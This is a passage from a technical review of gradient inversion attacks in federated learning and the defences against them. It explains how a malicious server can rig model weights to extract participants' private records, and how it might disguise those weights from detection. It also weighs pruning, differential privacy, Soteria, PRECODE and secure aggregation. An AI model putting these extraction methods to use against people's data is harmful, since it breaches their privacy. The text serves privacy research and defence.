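The ELU result depends on setting the function's scale parameter to zero, which turns it into ReLU. This parameter is part of the architecture, and the paper elsewhere rules out changing the activation function. The server could probably have achieved the same effect by enlarging the weights, because ELU's slope also approaches zero for very negative inputs.

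Scaling does not help with leaky ReLU, because its slope for negative inputs is constant. Leaky ReLU still does not stop threshold bins, though Boenisch and colleagues suggest it as a defence against trap weights, since it makes every image contribute to every row. In the example with three images, let the slope for negative inputs be 0.1. Image A now contributes a signal of 0.04 to both unit 2 and unit 3, and subtracting the rows removes it. Image C cancels as before, and B remains with a signal of −0.1 − (−0.01) = −0.09. Dividing the difference between the rows by the difference between the bias gradients gives B exactly. For the top bin, the attacker needs one more unit, with a threshold above every score.

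### Certifying that a record is alone

None of these attacks can always distinguish an isolated record from a mixture. In April 2026, Diana and colleagues solved this problem with VGIA (verifiable gradient inversion attack), which searches for good thresholds over several rounds and tests whether each record is isolated.

Each threshold defines a hyperplane in the space of possible records, with the unit on for records on one side and off for those on the other. The server chooses the later layers' weights so that the same later ReLUs are on for every record. The derivative of the output with respect to unit i is then a constant, g_i, which the server can calculate. It divides each row of the weight gradient by g_i and subtracts neighbouring rows, which leaves

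s = β_1 x_1 + β_2 x_2 + …,

a sum over the records between the two hyperplanes. The numbers β depend on how far the network's prediction is from each record's correct answer.

In the next round, the server divides the region with more hyperplanes and draws new weights for the last layer, so that each β changes by a different factor. It then checks whether the old sum s is a combination of the sums for the new, smaller regions. If it is, each of these regions contains at most one record.

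For example, suppose a region contains the records (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with β values of 2 and 3, so that s = (2, 3, 5). In the next round, the β values are 1 and 2. If a new hyperplane separates the records, the new sums are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 2). Twice the first plus 1.5 times the second gives (2, 3, 5), so the test succeeds. If both records are still in the same region, the only non-zero sum is (1, 2, 3). No multiple of it equals (2, 3, 5), so the test fails and the server divides the region again. With random weights and exact arithmetic, the test is correct with probability 1 if the records in the region are linearly independent.

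Once a record is alone, the attacker can recover it by dividing by the difference in bias gradients, after the same rescaling. The attacker can then find the correct answer, such as the person's income, by searching for the one value consistent with β.

Diana and colleagues attacked a participant with 2,048 census records, using a first layer of 1,000 units. VGIA recovered every record in 11 rounds with no false ones, and had certified them all by round 12. An earlier hyperplane attack took 20 rounds, even when given the smallest distance between any two records' scores. After four rounds, the earlier attack had produced nearly 1,000 true records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart. On smartphone motion data, rounding errors kept both attacks from recovering every record.

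The guarantee requires participants to compute one gradient over the same full dataset in every round. When a participant with 1,024 records took several local steps, false records reappeared. With one local epoch and batches of 512, VGIA recovered 804 records correctly and 182 falsely after 30 rounds. With five epochs and batches of 128, it recovered 259 correctly and 27 falsely. VGIA also needs many rounds. A hospital or bank may take part in every round, but Pasquini and colleagues note that in large deployments a user will probably take part only once.

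### Can participants notice?

Du et al. and Guo et al. consider malicious servers unrealistic because participants could spot an altered model. Anyone who knows the intended architecture can see inserted layers. Attacks that change only the weights are harder to rule out, but each published method leaves traces.

Threshold bins produce a weight matrix of rank 1, which a defender can easily test for. Fowl and colleagues respond that the server can randomise a few entries, shuffle the bins and add ordinary rows, and they do not believe a defender can defeat the attack by analysing the model. Randomising a few entries raises the rank but leaves the rows almost parallel. Random rows of this length are nearly perpendicular, so checking the angles between rows would still reveal the bins.

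Boenisch and colleagues point out that trap weights with s = 0.99 have a distribution almost indistinguishable from a normal one. Their exact recipe is still easy to recognise, because if the positive and negative weights of a row are each sorted by size, every positive weight is exactly s times the size of its negative counterpart. A server could avoid this by drawing the positive and negative weights separately, but the average weight would still be slightly negative, by about 0.4% of the standard deviation. For 1,000 units and photographs of 224×224 pixels, that is about 50 times the variation expected by chance. But training can also shift the average, and Boenisch and colleagues argue that a participant who has not seen the other participants' data can't be certain whether training or manipulation produced the weights.

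Pass-through kernels are probably the easiest to notice. Boenisch and colleagues suggest replacing the 1s with other positive numbers and filling the unused filters with random weights, but each pass-through kernel still has a single non-zero entry. *ARES* relies on such kernels and on identical rows. It argues that participants would reject a changed architecture, but reports no test of whether they would notice its weights.

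Participants could also notice that an altered model predicts badly, because the loss on their own data would jump. Boenisch and colleagues reply that participants with unusual data often see poor predictions anyway, and that the server can attack a few participants in a few rounds and train normally otherwise. Participants could also search the gradient for their own data before sending it. This would expose trap weights, where single rows contain whole images, but would miss most threshold bins, where the images appear only after subtraction.

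*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023) presents an attack designed to go unnoticed. According to Diana and colleagues, the server trains the shared model to hide that it amplifies one example's gradient, then extracts the example with a secret decoder. The attack requires auxiliary data, while threshold bins and VGIA need little or none.

Tests for known patterns would therefore catch careless servers, but a server that knows the tests can adapt to them. Detection also depends on participants having control of the software. Boenisch and colleagues note that users may have no say in how a closed application runs training on their device, and the company that supplies the application may also run the server.

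## Defences and what they cost

Some defences limit what a model reveals when the attacker has not altered it. A designer can change the network so that its gradient contains too few equations to determine the training data, or a participant can change the gradient before sending it. Differential privacy is the only change to the gradient that provably limits what any attack can learn from it, whereas the others have only resisted particular attacks.

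### Fewer filters and larger strides

A designer can make a layer rank-deficient by giving it fewer filters or a larger stride. LeNet's first layer has 3,072 unknown pixel values. With an invertible activation, each of its 12 filters supplies 256 weight constraints and 75 gradient constraints. Nine filters would supply 2,979 constraints, which is 93 too few even before subtracting duplicates. Raising the stride from 2 to 4 has a larger effect because it leaves each filter only 64 positions. The 12 filters then supply 768 weight constraints and 900 gradient constraints, just over half the number the attacker needs.

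A shortage of equations works best as a defence in the first layer. Zhu and Blaschko point out that virtual constraints pass only to later layers, so they can't make up for equations missing from the first. Narrowing a later layer may achieve little. In CNN6-d, it hardly affected gradient matching on CIFAR-10.

Fewer filters and larger strides also discard information that the network may need for its task. Zhu and Blaschko measured the effect on accuracy only for removing skip connections.

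### Removing skip connections

Suppose a block without activation functions receives 16 channels of 8×8 values, 1,024 in total. Its first 3×3 convolution reduces the 16 channels to two, and its second expands them back to 16. Without a skip connection, an attacker who has worked back to the first convolution has 128 weight constraints and 288 gradient constraints for the 1,024 unknowns.

With a skip connection, the attacker uses the second convolution's 288 gradient constraints to solve for the 128 values between the convolutions. The subtraction described earlier then gives all 1,024 input values. In an ordinary ResNet, a ReLU follows the addition, so the subtraction works only where the sum is positive.

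Zhu and Blaschko tested removing skip connections from a ResNet-18 with a quarter of the usual width. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with the gradient matching of Geiping and colleagues. Cutting the skip connection of the third of its eight blocks nearly tripled the mean squared error of the reconstructed images, while cutting the eighth block's connection changed the error little. Both variants classified images at least as accurately as the original network.

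The layer sizes explain the difference, if the network had the usual layout for 32×32 images. The third block, the first to shrink the map, receives 16,384 values. Without the skip connection, its first convolution supplies 8,192 weight constraints and 4,608 gradient constraints, which is 3,584 too few. With the connection, the block's output and its second convolution supply 17,408 constraints, which is just enough. The eighth block receives only 2,048 values, and its first convolution alone supplies over 147,000 gradient constraints.

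However, the shortage in the third block does not rule out exact recovery. The network's first convolution expands 3,072 pixel values to 16,384, which creates 13,312 virtual constraints, although ReLU makes these less effective. Zhu and Blaschko also found that skip connections slightly improve gradient matching by making the search easier, even when the attacker has enough equations without them. Part of the extra error may therefore come from a harder search.

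The results for ResNet-101 are weaker evidence. Cutting the third block's connection raised the error from 0.96 to 1.8, and cutting the first block's raised it to 1.3. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 90.4% and 90.2% respectively. The rank analysis index was the same for all three networks, so it does not explain the increase in error. The errors were probably measured on pixel values standardised to a variance of one, because values between 0 and 1 cannot produce errors above 1. On that scale, a blank image of average colour would have an error of about 1, so by this measure the attack had already failed on the original network.

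Even a real shortage of equations rules out exact recovery only when the attacker has nothing but the gradient. The attacker in these tests also assumed that neighbouring pixels are similar, which is a weak assumption about photographs. With a stronger assumption, *ARES* reconstructed photographs at over 50 dB from about half as many equations as pixel values. Its malicious server had chosen kernels that suited the method, so a passive attacker would probably do worse. Even so, a designer can't use the number of missing equations to measure how much of the picture stays hidden.

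### Choosing the activation function

Zhang and colleagues, who compared convolutional networks with transformers, also tested which components make a network leak training data. They converted a ResNet-50 step by step into ConvNeXt-T and attacked each version with gradient matching on CIFAR-10. The table lists the changes most relevant to a defender.

| Change | PSNR before | PSNR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
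|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the image into 4×4 squares in the first layer | 10.6 dB | 13.0 dB | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Remove the activation and maximum pooling after the first layer | 13.4 dB | 15.4 dB | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| Replace ReLU with GELU | 15.4 dB | 12.4 dB | 84.6% | 84.4% |
| Keep only one activation layer per block | 12.4 dB | 29.9 dB | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Replace batch normalisation with layer normalisation | 30.6 dB | 36.9 dB | 84.9% | 85.0% |

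Switching from ReLU to GELU made the reconstructions worse, so GELU's smoothness does not explain why ConvNeXt-T leaks so much more than ResNet-50. The number of activation layers mattered far more. Removing the ReLU after the skip connection's addition helped the attacker most. This fits the algebra, because that ReLU sets every negative sum to zero.

A defender could therefore keep several activation layers in each block, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point in this test. Zhang and colleagues made the changes cumulatively and in one order, so the effects might differ in another network. They also added biases to the convolutions in the same step as layer normalisation. Keeping batch normalisation has a drawback too, because GradInversion uses its stored statistics.

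No activation function is safest against every attack. ReLU removes weight constraints and makes gradient matching harder, but its zeros let *SPEAR* separate the inputs in a batch at a fully connected layer. Leaky ReLU removes those zeros but restores the equations R-GAP uses. Guo and colleagues advise against the sigmoid because CI-Net succeeds against networks that use it, but avoiding the sigmoid does not protect against attacks that rely on ReLU.

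How well ReLU protects training data also depends on the data. In Bouros and Liavas's tests on fully connected networks, ReLU protected TinyImageNet pictures much better than leaky ReLU, because few units were active. But on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, their best attack worked about equally well on both, with an LPIPS of 0.47 for ReLU and 0.48 for leaky ReLU.

A designer could use ReLU in the convolutions and GELU in the fully connected head. The convolutions would still discard information, and the head would produce hardly any exact zeros for *SPEAR* to exploit. None of these experiments included this combination, and the Cocktail Party Attack might still separate the features because it doesn't need exact zeros in the signals.

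### Pruning the gradient

A participant who prunes a gradient replaces the entries smallest in magnitude with zeros. In the first example of a fully connected layer, the weight gradient had the rows (0.08, 0.36, 0.20) and (−0.10, −0.45, −0.25). If the participant keeps the three entries largest in magnitude and the whole bias gradient, dividing the second row's remaining entries by its bias gradient, −0.5, still gives two of the three input values exactly, 0.9 and 0.5. Every row is a multiple of the same input, so pruning removes each row's entries for the darkest pixels first and leaves entries for the brightest pixels in more than one row.

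A convolution has no such copies. Pruning 90% of the gradient of LeNet's first layer leaves only 90 of the layer's 900 gradient constraints. An attacker who has recovered the layer's pre-activations still has its weight constraints. Pruning should also hinder *SPEAR*, because the attacker can no longer tell whether a zero comes from the ReLU or the pruning.

According to *CENSOR* (2025), pruning does not always stop existing attacks. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) reports a language model's performance under pruning, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.72 with 75% of the gradient pruned, 0.67 with 90%, 0.61 with 95% and 0.45 with 99%. Image networks may tolerate pruning better or worse.

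Some participants send fewer numbers for efficiency. Guo and colleagues attacked a setup in which participants trained only a few small matrices added to vision transformers and sent only the gradients of those matrices. The attack still recovered small photographs fairly well but failed on full-sized ImageNet pictures.

### Noise and differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what the participant sends. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible messages. The guarantee is

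P(the message from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(the message from D′ is in S) + γ.

The privacy budget ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. γ is a small allowance for failure. To achieve the guarantee, the participant usually clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adds random noise to every entry of the sum of the clipped gradients. The noise has a standard deviation of C times a chosen noise multiplier.

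The guarantee holds for any architecture and any attack. Weight sharing does not weaken it, because clipping limits the combined contribution of all the patches in an image. The guarantee protects against the server only if participants add the noise before the server receives their gradients. It does not rule out all leakage, and *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) warns that it may not protect attributes of the data.

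Clipping alone gives no such guarantee, and *SPEAR* is unaffected by it. Small amounts of noise also give little protection when the gradient contains many copies of the same information. Even with the strongest noise in its tests, *SPEAR* was about as accurate as the attack of Geiping and colleagues on gradients without noise. Zhu and Blaschko found that widening every layer makes reconstructions less noisy, because it gives the attacker more equations to average over.

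Bouros and Liavas measured how much noise it takes to stop their attacks on batches of 32. They could still recognise some images when the noise had as much total energy as the clipped gradient in a fully connected network, and about 32 times as much in VGG-16.

Those results do not show that differential privacy fails, because the noise multiplier for VGG-16 was only 0.00256. The noise still had a lot of energy because the network has about 138 million parameters. Participants who want a meaningful guarantee often use a multiplier of around 1, which would make the noise about 390 times larger. Bouros and Liavas acknowledge that their noise levels may correspond to weak guarantees. They added noise only to the gradients they attacked and did not train with it, so they did not measure its effect on accuracy.

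Loss of accuracy is the main obstacle to using clipping and noise. In the tests on language models, they greatly reduced the model's usefulness even at privacy budgets too large to guarantee much privacy. Noise weakened the paper's attack, Grab, but did not stop it even when the model had lost most of its usefulness. Zhang and colleagues also found that more noise reduced both accuracy and attack success, and that a transformer leaked more than a ResNet at the same noise level. They suggest adding noise only to the layers that leak most, such as the first. That may stop known attacks with less loss of accuracy, but it does not guarantee privacy for the participant's whole message, because the other layers' gradients remain exact.

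### Soteria and PRECODE

Two well-known defences disturb the features inside the network to avoid this drawback. Soteria, from *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective* (2020), changes the features at one fully connected layer. It looks for features close to the originals that would lead an attacker to reconstruct a very different image. In practice this works like pruning that layer's gradient.

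Soteria could mislead an attack such as R-CONV, which divides gradients in the fully connected layer to find out which ReLUs were off. If a feature is missing because Soteria removed it, the attacker will wrongly conclude that its unit was off. But Soteria doesn't change the gradients of the convolution kernels, so an attacker who uses gradient matching can leave the defended layer out of the comparison.

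The paper that introduced Soteria reports that it gives much stronger privacy against DLG and the attack of Geiping and colleagues on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy. That paper's title includes the word "provable", but *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* concludes that Soteria gives no provable privacy protection.

*PRECODE* (2021) adds a module that randomises the features. One fully connected layer, the encoder, turns the features into the means and standard deviations of k distributions. The module draws one random number from each, and a second fully connected layer turns these numbers back into features. The prediction and the gradient therefore depend on a random draw that the attacker does not know. By default the module sits just before the classifier, according to *Combining Stochastic Defenses to Resist Gradient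 Inversion* (2022).

The oldest attack, which divides the encoder's weight gradient by its bias gradient, still recovers the features of a single image exactly if the encoder has a bias. This works because the encoder receives the true features as input, and the random draw affects only the encoder's outputs.

*Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks* (2023) found that an attacker can leave the module's gradients out of the matching and reconstruct the training data from the gradients of other layers. To prevent this, the designer has to place the module near the input, which lowers accuracy and adds many parameters. In the narrow ResNet-18, a module with k = 256 would need about 98,000 weights before the classifier but 12.6 million after the first convolution.

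The paper therefore builds the module from convolutions, whose number of weights does not depend on the size of the map. Weight sharing also prevents the simple division, because the encoder's gradient now sums over all positions. In tests on three architectures and six datasets, this version improved privacy and sometimes accuracy. The tests used three gradient-matching attacks, so they show resistance to that family of attacks but do not guarantee privacy.

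### Mixing more patches

Participants can also hide an image among others. The gradient of LeNet's first layer mixes 256 patches for one image and 8,192 for a batch of 32. If 100 participants each use a batch of 32 and the server sees only the sum of their gradients, that sum mixes 819,200 patches. In each case, the server receives only 900 numbers for that layer. In larger batches, fewer units in a fully connected layer are activated by just one image.

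Taking many local training steps protects data less than one might expect. Twenty images contain 5,120 patches in LeNet's first layer, and repeated passes over them add new signals but no new patches. In Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 with local batches of 16, a server that could simulate the training reached 14.5 dB after one local epoch and 14.9 dB after five. With batches of one, which require more steps per epoch, it reached 12.0 dB after one epoch and 11.5 dB after five. Local steps also did little to stop *SPEAR* on fully connected networks.

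Guo and colleagues recommend using larger batches, several local steps and more complex networks, and checking the model that the server sends. Their advice is easy to follow and is consistent with their results for the attacks they tested. It is less reassuring for a network with a wide fully connected layer, where *SPEAR++* has separated the examples in batches of 150.

*SPEAR* suggests secure aggregation over many participants as a defence, because the attack's running time grows exponentially with the number of images. Secure aggregation leaves the average gradient unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy, although it requires extra computation and communication. It cryptographically guarantees that the server learns only the sum of the gradients, but a malicious server can still choose model weights that make this sum reveal training data.

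Combining secure aggregation with differential privacy addresses this weakness. Each participant clips their gradients and adds a small share of the noise, so the sum contains enough noise for the privacy guarantee as long as enough participants add their share. The accuracy loss shrinks as more participants join, because the same total noise is spread over more data. A handful of hospitals training a model together would therefore benefit much less than a network of millions of phones.
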